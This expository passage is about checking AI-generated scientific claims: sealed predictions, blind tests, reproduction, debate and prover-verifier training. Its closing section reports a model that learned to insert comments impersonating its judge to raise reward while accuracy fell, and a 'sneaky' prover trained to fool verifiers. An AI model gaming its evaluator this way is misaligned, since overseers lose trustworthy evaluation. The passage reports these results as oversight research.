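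Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long enough description in ordinary words may be possible for any concept, but argue that it would be clumsy. If English had no word for "house", people would have to describe one every time, and could not form "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are useful, but it does not support the stronger claim in their title.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained such words in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, "accurate" or "single", as a starting point. They added "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, to 700 ordinary questions and paired each question with answers that had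 the intended property, such as flattering the user. Training raised the probability of these answers relative to the model's usual ones by changing only the new word's embedding.

To find out what a word had come to mean, the researchers asked the model for synonyms and gave it a twelve-question questionnaire. A second model condensed the questionnaire answers into one description. The researchers then replaced the new word in the request with a synonym or the description and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way as with the new word, a test they call plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% means the model answered as usual, and 100% means its answers had the property as strongly as the training examples did.

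| Intended property | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions worked well on average, but a model's description of its own word can be wrong. Gemma gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms for the word that made it use "like" more often, but plug-in evaluation showed that they had almost no effect. The word's embedding had started at "single", so the synonyms probably reflect that starting point rather than the meaning the word acquired in training.

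A poor translation can also pass the test. The description of the "wrong" word called for random words, strings of characters and misspellings, and it scored 127%. An answer made of these is wrong, but so is a fluent answer with a false date, and a score for wrongness doesn't distinguish them. A reviewer would have to compare the answers to see whether the description had reproduced the word's effect or had scored highly for another reason.

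In an early experiment with a word that meant "single sentence", Gemma gave "lack" as one of its synonyms. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such a word a "machine-only synonym". It works on the models but means nothing to a person, so a translation can pass the plug-in test without people understanding it. To check understanding, people have to read the description and predict what the model will do, much as they sorted alloys in the use test.

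In most of these experiments, people chose the concept and already had a name for it, so the researchers could compare a model's description with the right answer. The concept closest to a machine's own was "likely", meaning an answer to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to its ordinary answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with a trained word and 28% of the time when shown five examples instead. But Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether people could learn to recognise a "likely" answer.

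### Understanding a design that already works

Physicists have had more success with machine-designed experiments. Mario Krenn's programs search for arrangements of optical parts that produce a required quantum state. Krenn reports in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) that the programs have found arrangements no human physicist could find, and that laboratories have built many of them. People usually need weeks to understand why a design works.

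An example from 2017 is a new way to entangle photons, which means linking them so that describing each one separately cannot account for the results of measuring them together. In its simplest form, the method uses two crystals that can each turn laser light into a pair of photons. The photons' paths overlap so exactly that no measurement can reveal which crystal emitted a pair. If each crystal emits a different kind of pair, the photons are in a combination of both possibilities, which makes them entangled.

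Krenn wanted to reach such explanations faster, but found he could not say what counted as understanding. He adopted a criterion that the philosopher Henk de Regt developed with Dennis Dieks. By this criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". The criterion concerns what people can do, so a feeling of insight is not enough.

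In 2021, Krenn's group introduced Theseus, a program that represents experiments as graphs and removes every part a design doesn't need. Each point in a graph is a photon's path to a detector, and each line is a crystal that can send a pair of photons along the two paths it joins. All the detectors fire together when the active crystals' lines touch every point exactly once.

Four points joined in a square can be divided into connected pairs in two ways, one for each pair of opposite sides. Adding the two diagonals allows a third way. Each way can contribute one term to the quantum state, so a physicist can see from the drawing that four photons can now share three possibilities instead of two. She has recognised a consequence without calculating it, as de Regt's criterion requires.

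Krenn and Champion describe a similar case, in which one of Theseus's solutions produced heralded entanglement for two-level particles. In heralded entanglement, a separate signal indicates that the entangled photons exist. The group immediately recognised the structure that made the solution work and extended it to particles with more levels. Extending the solution is better evidence of understanding than predicting what Theseus would do next, because whether the extended design works depends on physics rather than on the program.

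The evidence is one researcher's account of his own group's work, with no count of the designs that nobody managed to understand. Krenn and Champion also claim that any solution people could not find must contain new ideas they can learn from. This seems too strong, because a program may succeed only by trying more combinations than a person could, in which case there may be nothing to learn except the answer.

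### A false concept can be taught too

Krenn and Champion have also turned de Regt's criterion into a test of teaching, related to the Turing test. Teaching a concept successfully shows only that learners can pick up a pattern, and the pattern may be a mistake.

Suppose someone altered AlphaZero so that it overvalued knights at the edge of the board, where they are usually weak. Its moves would follow a simple pattern that a student network could learn. Strong players rarely put their knights there, so the pattern might well pass the novelty filter too. Grandmasters who studied its moves would choose the same moves more often and play worse chess.

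The AlphaZero trial could not have detected this, because AlphaZero supplied both the lessons and the answers used for marking. AlphaZero is so strong that its moves are probably good, but agreement with it is an imperfect measure. In one puzzle it forced an immediate draw, and a grandmaster objected that other moves preserved the draw while giving the opponent chances to make a mistake. The marking counted any of those moves as an error.

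Learners should therefore improve on a score that doesn't come from the teacher. In chess, an unrelated engine could play out the position after each learner's move and record how often the learner's side wins. For endings with very few pieces, complete tables give the true result. The researchers left these positions out of the trial because they considered them trivial, but including a few would have given scores that don't depend on any engine's judgement.

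A better trial would also include a sham concept, which looks like a real one but has no common idea behind it. The earlier version of the AlphaZero study came close to this. Schut and colleagues used random directions to choose positions and trained student networks on them, but they did not give such positions to the players. A full trial could run as follows:

1. The researchers choose a real concept and a random direction, and use the same procedure to collect positions for each. They match the two sets for difficulty and for how surprising AlphaZero's moves are.
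2. They fix the test positions and the scoring before anyone sees a lesson.
3. They assign players at random to one of the two lessons. Neither the players nor the people who run the sessions know which lesson is the sham.
4. All players take the same test before and after, on new positions for the real concept. An independent engine scores their moves.
5. The researchers subtract the average gain of the sham group from that of the other group.

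The sham lesson still shows AlphaZero's real moves, so players get the same practice and the same encouragement to look for odd ideas. It lacks only the concept that the moves in the real lesson have in common. If players who learn the real concept solve 4 more puzzles than before and the sham group solves 3 more, the concept accounts for 1 of the 4 extra puzzles.

Detecting a difference that small takes many people. If individual gains typically vary by about 2 puzzles, the usual formula gives 63 players per group, or 126 in total, which is more than the number of world champions. Researchers could recruit weaker players, but the concept may be too hard for them. They could also teach every grandmaster several real and several sham concepts in random order, then compare each player's gains from the two kinds.

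The same design works in fields without an engine, provided that answers can be checked independently of the teacher. Metallurgists could learn either "lattice reluctance" or a sham version of it, and then predict which alloys will crack. Tests on the alloys would show whose predictions were right.

### When nobody can learn the concept

If players fail to improve, the concept may still be real, because the lesson may have been too short or its examples badly chosen. The grandmasters had one hour for all their concepts, and one of their puzzles was a drawn position with many acceptable moves, which taught them little. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. These answers counted as failures, although the players had noticed the idea and just didn't trust it enough to play it.

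Using a concept can also take more calculation than a person can manage. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its queen to a corner while Black was threatening an attack on the king. The move works only because a precise tactical reply stops the attack. The grandmaster admired the reply but would have been "really worried" to play that way. Someone who cannot calculate the reply in time is right to choose a safer move, even if she understands the plan.

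Failure to teach a concept to another network is also weak evidence that the concept isn't real. The filter that removed 97.6% of the candidates used one kind of student and a small set of examples. It was a sensible way to choose what to show four busy people, but some of the discarded directions may represent real concepts that this student could not learn.

A reviewer who cannot translate a machine's concept should record it as untranslated rather than false. She can still have the system apply the concept to new cases and check the results, as long as they are stated in terms she already understands.

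## Testing claims about the natural world by prediction and reproduction

A theorem prover can't check whether a claim about an alloy or a virus is true. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, point out that natural scientists have no agreed axioms from which to derive such claims. Even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity contradict each other. Where a field has a settled theory, a theorem prover can check whether a proposed formula follows from it, and Cornelio and colleagues recommend doing so. But this check rejects anything that contradicts the theory, which a real discovery may do. It would have rejected Max Planck's 1900 formula for the light given off by hot objects, which didn't follow from the physics of the time.

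For a claim about nature, the best substitute for a certificate is a prediction that comes true and would probably have failed if the claim were false (a high likelihood ratio). The reviewer doesn't need to know how the system arrived at it. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) borrows the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists discover an idea and how they justify it. August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and chemists could test the structure without knowing how he had thought of it.

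### How to run a sealed test

1. The system states its predictions as measurements that both supporters and doubters accept, such as how many loading cycles an alloy survives. Each prediction includes a margin of error, so that everyone knows what would count as a failure.
2. The reviewer keeps the predictions that disagree with current theory.
3. She seals them before the data exist.
4. A team with no access to the system, and no knowledge of the predictions, makes the measurements.
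5. She compares the system's score with that of the simplest rival predictor.

The second step saves the most work. If "lattice reluctance" and hardness both imply that alloy A will outlast alloy B, the result cannot favour either concept. The reviewer should look for pairs of alloys for which the two predict different outcomes.

The robot scientist Adam applied this principle to competing hypotheses about yeast genes, choosing experiments that would discriminate between them and running the experiments itself (King 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). In a 2004 trial on genes whose functions were already known, King's team found that this strategy cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Such savings matter more now because, as Cory-Wright argues in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*,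 AI systems propose hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them.

Sealing predictions prevents anyone from changing them after seeing the results. The system's owner can deposit the predictions with a journal, or publish a hash of the file and reveal the file later. Neither method stops someone from sealing many files and revealing only the one that matches the results. Ten yes-or-no predictions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so sealing a file for each set guarantees that one will be entirely correct. The reviewer should therefore accept only one file, registered in advance, and publish every prediction in it.

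The data used to test a prediction must not exist yet, because a model may have seen any existing data. In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) warns that using only results from after a model's training cutoff is not enough, because the system may search the internet during the test. A paper's findings may also have spread through talks, lecture slides and forum posts before the paper appeared.

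Walter Adams's measurement of the companion of Sirius shows why the fourth step matters. General relativity predicts that light loses energy as it leaves a dense star, which shifts it towards red. Arthur Eddington calculated a shift for this star equivalent to about 20 kilometres per second and asked Adams to look for it. In the mid-1920s Adams reported 21, but modern measurements give about 80. Eddington had overestimated the star's radius, and glare from Sirius had contaminated Adams's spectra, so a wrong measurement confirmed a wrong prediction. Nobody can prove that Eddington's figure influenced Adams, but he would have been less likely to accept 21 if he had not known it.

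### Forty compounds from a library of 10,000

In an invented example, an AI system scores 10,000 compounds for their ability to block a bacterial enzyme. Nobody understands the score. The system's stated reason is that high-scoring compounds "flex in step" with a pocket in the enzyme. Earlier tests suggest that 500 of the compounds (5%) are active.

The system seals a list of the 40 compounds with the highest scores. An outside laboratory receives them mixed with other compounds, under code numbers, and finds that 12 of the 40 are active. Forty compounds chosen at random would contain 2 active ones on average. The probability of getting 12 or more by chance is

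$$P(X\ge 12)=\sum_{k=12}^{40}\frac{\binom{500}{k}\binom{9500}{40-k}}{\binom{10000}{40}}\approx 3\times 10^{-7}$$

or about 1 in 3 million. The top of the fraction counts the ways to draw k active compounds and 40 − k inactive ones, and the bottom counts all ways to draw 40.

The reviewer can conclude that high-scoring compounds in this library are more likely to pass this laboratory test, but not yet that the flexing explanation is right, or even that the score contains anything new. The system may just have picked large, greasy molecules, which often stick to proteins indiscriminately.

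To find out, she tests the 40 largest compounds in the library. If 11 of them are active, choosing by size alone would have done almost as well as the AI. She also pairs each of the system's choices with a low-scoring compound of the same size. If 11 of these partners are active, size explains the result. If only 3 are, the score probably measures something besides size, but the evidence is much weaker than it first appeared. A gap of 12 to 3 between two equally good groups of 40 would arise by chance about 1 time in 100, compared with 1 in 3 million for the original result. The original result looked stronger mostly because it compared the system with random choice, the weakest available baseline.

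Testing the stated reason takes a different experiment. Biochemists could alter the enzyme so that its pocket no longer flexes. If the compounds block the altered enzyme just as well, the explanation is wrong, although the score is still useful for choosing compounds. If the compounds no longer block it, the explanation has passed one test. But the alteration may also have changed the pocket's shape, so the biochemists would need to test a second altered enzyme whose pocket has a new shape but flexes normally.

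### Blind tests of protein structure

Biologists have run a blind test much like this one, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape by experiment can take years. The organisers collect chains whose shapes experimenters are about to find or have just found but not published. Teams submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors score them without knowing which team made which prediction.

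The main score is the average of the percentages of the chain's units that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 angstroms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 angstroms wide.) If the four percentages are 50, 75, 90 and 97, the score is 78.

In 2020 the assessors found that "group 427", Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, was far ahead of about a hundred others, with a median score of 92.4. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 angstroms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, had tried for about ten years to work out the shape of one protein from X-ray data. His group did it in half an hour using AlphaFold's prediction as a starting point.

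CASP is looser than the five-step procedure because experimenters have already found some of the shapes when the teams make their predictions, and the organisers don't look for chains on which a prediction would contradict current theory. But the shapes are unpublished, the assessors don't know whose prediction they are scoring, and each team competes with strong rivals, so the result is very good evidence that AlphaFold predicts well. That evidence covers only the kind of shapes that CASP tested. Mo cites a later analysis of 74 structures of cell-surface receptors in which the newer AlphaFold 3 captured the overall shape but often misplaced the smaller molecules that bind to the receptors. She also cites evidence that predictions AlphaFold marks as highly confident can contain errors. A correct final shape also doesn't explain how the chain folds into it, so biologists still have to study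 that separately.

### Google's co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. King describes it as a set of agents that generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses. Three laboratory tests from that year had quite different designs.

José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London gave an AI system a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. Certain stretches of DNA spread between bacteria inside virus shells, and the group had wanted to know how the same stretches could reach such different species. The system returned five hypotheses within two days. The first matched the group's own answer, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses and each kind of tail fits different bacteria.

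Testing a system on an unpublished answer requires no new experiments, but parts of the answer can easily reach the system beforehand. New Scientist reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same group, which showed that these stretches take tails from viruses. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, but in separate pieces. The system had therefore connected published facts, which is useful but less impressive than finding the mechanism from scratch.

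Gary Peltz at Stanford asked the system for drug targets against liver scarring, and it proposed three kinds of drug. Two of the three reduced scarring in small lumps of lab-grown liver tissue, while neither of the two alternatives Peltz chose himself did. He was right to test his own choices alongside the system's, but five drugs are far too few to show which of them predicts better. If two of the five drugs work and both Peltz and the system are guessing, both successes will be among the system's three choices 3 times in 10. A critic quoted by New Scientist also said that the successful drugs were already known to reduce scarring.

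In the third test, some existing drugs that the system proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Many compounds that do this later fail in patients.

### Viruses that work

In 2026 a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute published a test of new versions of the genome of ΦX174, a virus that infects gut bacteria, proposed by a generative model. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Собрать и объяснить* (2026), the laboratory tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 proved viable. This kind of result is hard to dispute, and a reviewer can see that a virus multiplies without understanding the model's concepts.

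The dispute is about how much the model contributed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the blogger eukaryote compares the model to a language model trained on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then prompted with that poem's first lines. The resulting poem would be mostly Coleridge's.

A comparison would help settle this. Researchers could make the same number of genomes without a model, by combining differences found among the virus's natural relatives, and count how many work. If 15 of 300 did, the model's 16 would be unremarkable. If none did, the model would probably have learned something about which changes can occur together. The model's success rate of about 5% isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

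### Four levels of reproduction

A successful prediction can still rest on a faulty measurement, so other people need to reproduce the result. "Reproduced" can mean four things, and each kind of check reveals different mistakes.

| What other people do | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code on the same data | Programming errors, misreported numbers | A bad method or bad data |
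| Reanalyse the same data their own way | A wrong statistical or physical interpretation | Faults in how the data were collected |
| Repeat the experiment | Luck, contamination, unreported conditions | A fault built into the procedure |
| Reach the result by another method | Faults in the original instrument or procedure | Assumptions that both methods share |

Rerunning the code from AI-run research can reveal a lot if the researchers release everything. Mo describes a study of two automated research systems that had chosen favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics, and reported the best of several runs. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the investigators needed the logs and code to find them. If an AI system does the rerunning, it should not see the published answer because, as Abram notes, a system that knows the answer can write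 convincing steps that lead to it without deriving anything.

Reanalysis was enough to undermine a widely reported result from 2023. A team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that an autonomous laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 targeted new compounds in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a program identified each product by comparing its X-ray pattern with the one expected for the target.

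Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues re-examined the published patterns and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found that many of the automated fits were poor and that the predicted compounds kept each metal in its own fixed positions. In real samples, two metals often share the same positions at random, which produces a more symmetrical crystal, and chemists already knew many of these mixed crystals. Ceder conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better but defended what the laboratory had achieved. Repeating the syntheses with the same software would have confirmed the 41 claimed successes, because the error was in the interpretation of the patterns.

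Repeating an experiment is the best way to find out whether its result was luck. Mo cites a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies gave a statistically significant result the second time. Repetition can also reveal contamination. In 2010 researchers reported that a bacterium from a Californian lake could build its DNA with arsenic in place of phosphorus. In 2012 other laboratories grew the same bacterium and found that it still needed phosphorus and that its DNA, when carefully purified, had no detectable arsenic in its structure.

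Repeating an experiment with the same equipment can reproduce the same error. In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team ran the experiment again with much shorter pulses and got the same result. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable in the timing system, which had affected both runs. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same underground laboratory, measured no difference from the speed of light.

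### The enzyme system Anthropic announced

These levels help sort out a disputed claim. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, reported an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists had asked Claude to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes and wrote reports on 20 candidate systems. One of the 20 had a partner gene beside the enzyme's gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

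The repeats are the easiest part to verify. Anyone with the sequences can search for them, which is close to having a certificate. There is also decent evidence that the repeats do something. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's team reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on one such virus and found that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules during infection. The original experimenters were not studying ART, so they had no reason to favour the claim. Anthropic then put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and again found small RNAs. The two experiments used different settings, so a quirk of either is unlikely to explain both results.

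Nobody yet knows what ART is for. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues think the small RNAs may direct the enzyme. But Perfil notes that the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs. Biologists could test the proposed role by predicting that infected cells contain DNA copies of the RNAs, and that the copies disappear when the enzyme is disabled. If the copies never appear, or appear without the enzyme, the proposed role is probably wrong.

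Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went well beyond this evidence when he told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*). Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, replied that the results don't demonstrate gene editing (Scripps News, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). So far, the main reason to expect gene editing is that the system resembles CRISPR.

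#### Who found it first?

Parts of the system were already known. A 2021 paper described the enzyme and a neighbouring non-coding region in a virus called MarsHill, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic acknowledges earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the partner protein. Amodei also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

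Mario Rodríguez Mestre disputes even the narrower claim. He recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, where he says his team had been studying the same system for years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports him saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. Recul adds that he kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He calls the two results "essentially the same finding". He doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately, and says he cannot demonstrate that it did. He thinks the search probably relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic said it did not train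 the model on user transcripts, and finds no established evidence that the company used his work.

If the Copenhagen group and Claude found the repeats independently, the group's work weakens Anthropic's claim to have found them first but strengthens the case that the pattern is real and worth noticing. If the group's material influenced Claude, the two findings are not fully separate evidence for the pattern.

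Yoon and colleagues offer session transcripts in which an agent examines the DNA and recognises the repeats. They also link this behaviour to internal signals in the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the agent looked at the sequences, but it can't rule out that something the model had learned earlier made this enzyme seem more interesting than the others. Mestre could establish his priority with dated drafts, but, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute, outsiders can't trace what the model learned from without the company's training records.

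### Explaining things that do not exist

The LK-99 episode shows why a reviewer shouldn't accept a surprising result just because someone has explained it. In July 2023 a South Korean team reported that a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. Every known superconductor needs either cold or enormous pressure. As evidence, the team presented a sharp drop in resistance near 104°C and a video of a sample half floating above a magnet.

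Nine days later Sinéad Griffin, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, posted calculations of how electrons would behave in such a compound. She found "flat bands", meaning that some electrons would have nearly the same energy however they moved. Physicists associate this feature with some high-temperature superconductors. Many people online treated the calculation as confirmation, although Griffin did not claim to have proved anything. Other theorists soon posted explanations of their own.

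Experimenters then found ordinary causes for both observations. The recipe also produces copper sulfide, whose resistance drops sharply near 104°C, when its crystal structure changes. Jianlin Luo's group in Beijing made a sample that was about 70% copper sulfide and saw a similar drop. Some samples tilted above a magnet because they were ferromagnetic, like iron, but more weakly. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew crystals without copper sulfide and found that they were purple, transparent and insulating.

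Griffin's calculation may have been correct for the structure she assumed, but it was poor evidence for superconductivity. Many materials with flat bands do not superconduct, so she could easily have found the bands whether or not the Korean claim was true. An AI system could now write a similar explanation for any reported effect in minutes, and another for its absence. The reviewer should count an explanation as evidence only if experimenters have confirmed the effect and the explanation predicts something they have not yet measured. For LK-99, the useful prediction was that a pure sample would have no resistance, and that prediction failed.

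### True claims that nobody can test yet

A reviewer who strictly demands successful predictions can also reject a true claim. If the earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year. In the late sixteenth century Tycho Brahe looked for this shift, found none, and took its absence as evidence against Copernicus. Friedrich Bessel first measured the shift convincingly in 1838, using the star 61 Cygni, which appears to move back and forth by about 0.6 arcseconds, or 1/6,000 of a degree. Tycho's best measurements were accurate to about 60 arcseconds, a hundred times too coarse to detect this movement.

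Sometimes scientists can measure something accurately but lack the concept they need to interpret the result. In 1815 the English physician William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, so their weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine weighs about 35.5 times as much as hydrogen, and more careful measurements confirmed the fraction. This seemed to refute Prout because chemists were treating chlorine as one kind of atom, when it is a mixture of two. About three-quarters of its atoms weigh 35 units and the rest weigh 37, which gives an average of 35.5. Frederick Soddy didn't introduce the concept of isotopes until 1913. Prout was much closer to the truth than the chlorine test suggested, though not exactly right, since atoms also contain neutrons.

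Anyone making an empty claim can also say that the right instrument does not exist yet. The reviewer can therefore ask how large the effect should be and how precise an instrument would have to be to detect it. A Copernican could have calculated both for any assumed distance to a star, and each better instrument would then have ruled out more distances. The reviewer can also ask for a smaller consequence that existing instruments can measure. If the system can supply neither, she cannot for now distinguish the claim from an empty one. If it can supply either, she should record the claim as untested, together with the measurement that would decide it.

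If the system also proposes the new instrument, she should first try it on things she can check in other ways. In 1609 Galileo let Venetian senators use his telescope to watch ships approach long before they could see them with the naked eye. After a demonstration in Bologna the following year, one critic wrote that the telescope worked wonders on earth but deceived in the heavens. His objection was reasonable, because the senators had confirmed only that the telescope worked on ships. Jesuit astronomers in Rome provided better evidence when they saw Jupiter's moons through their own telescopes.

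## Using other AI systems as checkers

AI systems produce results faster than people can check them, so reviewers will probably hand more of the checking to other AI systems. In a survey that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of the scientists who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. In their own experiment, a fresh agent reviewed every result the other agents produced, but nobody yet knows how often such reviews miss errors. A reviewer who can't follow the claim may not be able to follow the checker either. She can still test the checker on problems whose answers she already knows, as the Venetian senators tested the telescope on things they already knew.

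### Questions with known answers

Computer scientists showed in the 1980s that a weak judge can question a much stronger system without trusting it, in an exchange called an interactive proof. Suppose a system claims that two networks differ in structure, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. For example, a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours, but only the hexagon is in one piece. For networks with thousands of points, the judge may be unable to find the difference, and nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for every such pair.

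Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published this test in 1986:

1. The judge tosses a coin to pick one of the two networks and keeps the result secret.
2. She renames the points at random and sends the shuffled network to the system, called the prover.
3. The prover says which network she started from.
4. She repeats this 20 times, with a new coin toss and a new shuffle each time.

If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they have the same structure, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess. The chance of 20 lucky guesses is 1 in 1,048,576, so the likelihood ratio is over a million, as with 20 trials of Freivalds's test. The test works because the judge already knows the answers to her questions, while the prover can find them only by detecting the difference it claims to see.

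A reviewer can sometimes do the same in a laboratory. If a system claims to recognise alloys with high "lattice reluctance", she can send it coded samples, some with the property and some without, in random order. Shuffling removes every other clue from a network, but here she has to make sure herself that the samples don't also differ in some obvious way, such as colour.

The reviewer can't easily invent such questions about step 4,000 of a proof, because she doesn't know whether the step is right. To check it, she needs a second system that will look for an error.

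### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Suppose one system reports the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps and the other says it is wrong. The judge asks the first system for its value at the halfway point. If the second system accepts that value, the error must be in the second half of the calculation. Otherwise it is in the first half. The judge repeats this with the disputed half, and after 20 halvings only one step is left for her to check herself.

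*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The argument narrows to a call to a software library, and then to whether the installed version matches the library's documentation. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

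#### The early experiments

In the 2018 paper, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one of them lying, took turns choosing the pixels.

Later experiments used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues reported that human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after hearing one adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters and found that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

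These debaters could quote from the story, so the judges gained information as well as arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. A reviewer who lacks the concepts is in the same position as a judge who can read the passage, since she has the whole text but can't understand it.

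#### Results from 2026

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal therefore let the judge see the whole problem. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, compared with giving the judge only the solver's defence of its answer, and made no difference in the other two.

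The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges did much less checking once they had a critique, and took its objections on trust. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds added nothing measurable, so a reviewer may not need a full debate.

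The human results are less impressive than they first look. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific topics, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

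A coin toss would score 50%. If the judges were equally reliable about true and false statements, a verdict that is right 57.6% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.576/0.424, or about 1.4. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, has a p-value of 1.0, so it is no evidence of a benefit.

AI judges gave mixed results after reading debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

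### Training a system to convince a weaker verifier

Developers can also train a system to write answers that a weaker verifier can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept. They then trained the verifier on the sneaky prover's attempts and repeated the cycle. As training continued, people working under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the sneaky prover's less accurately.

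If the verifier never changes, the prover can learn to exploit its weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure results. The trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers before training was a third complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

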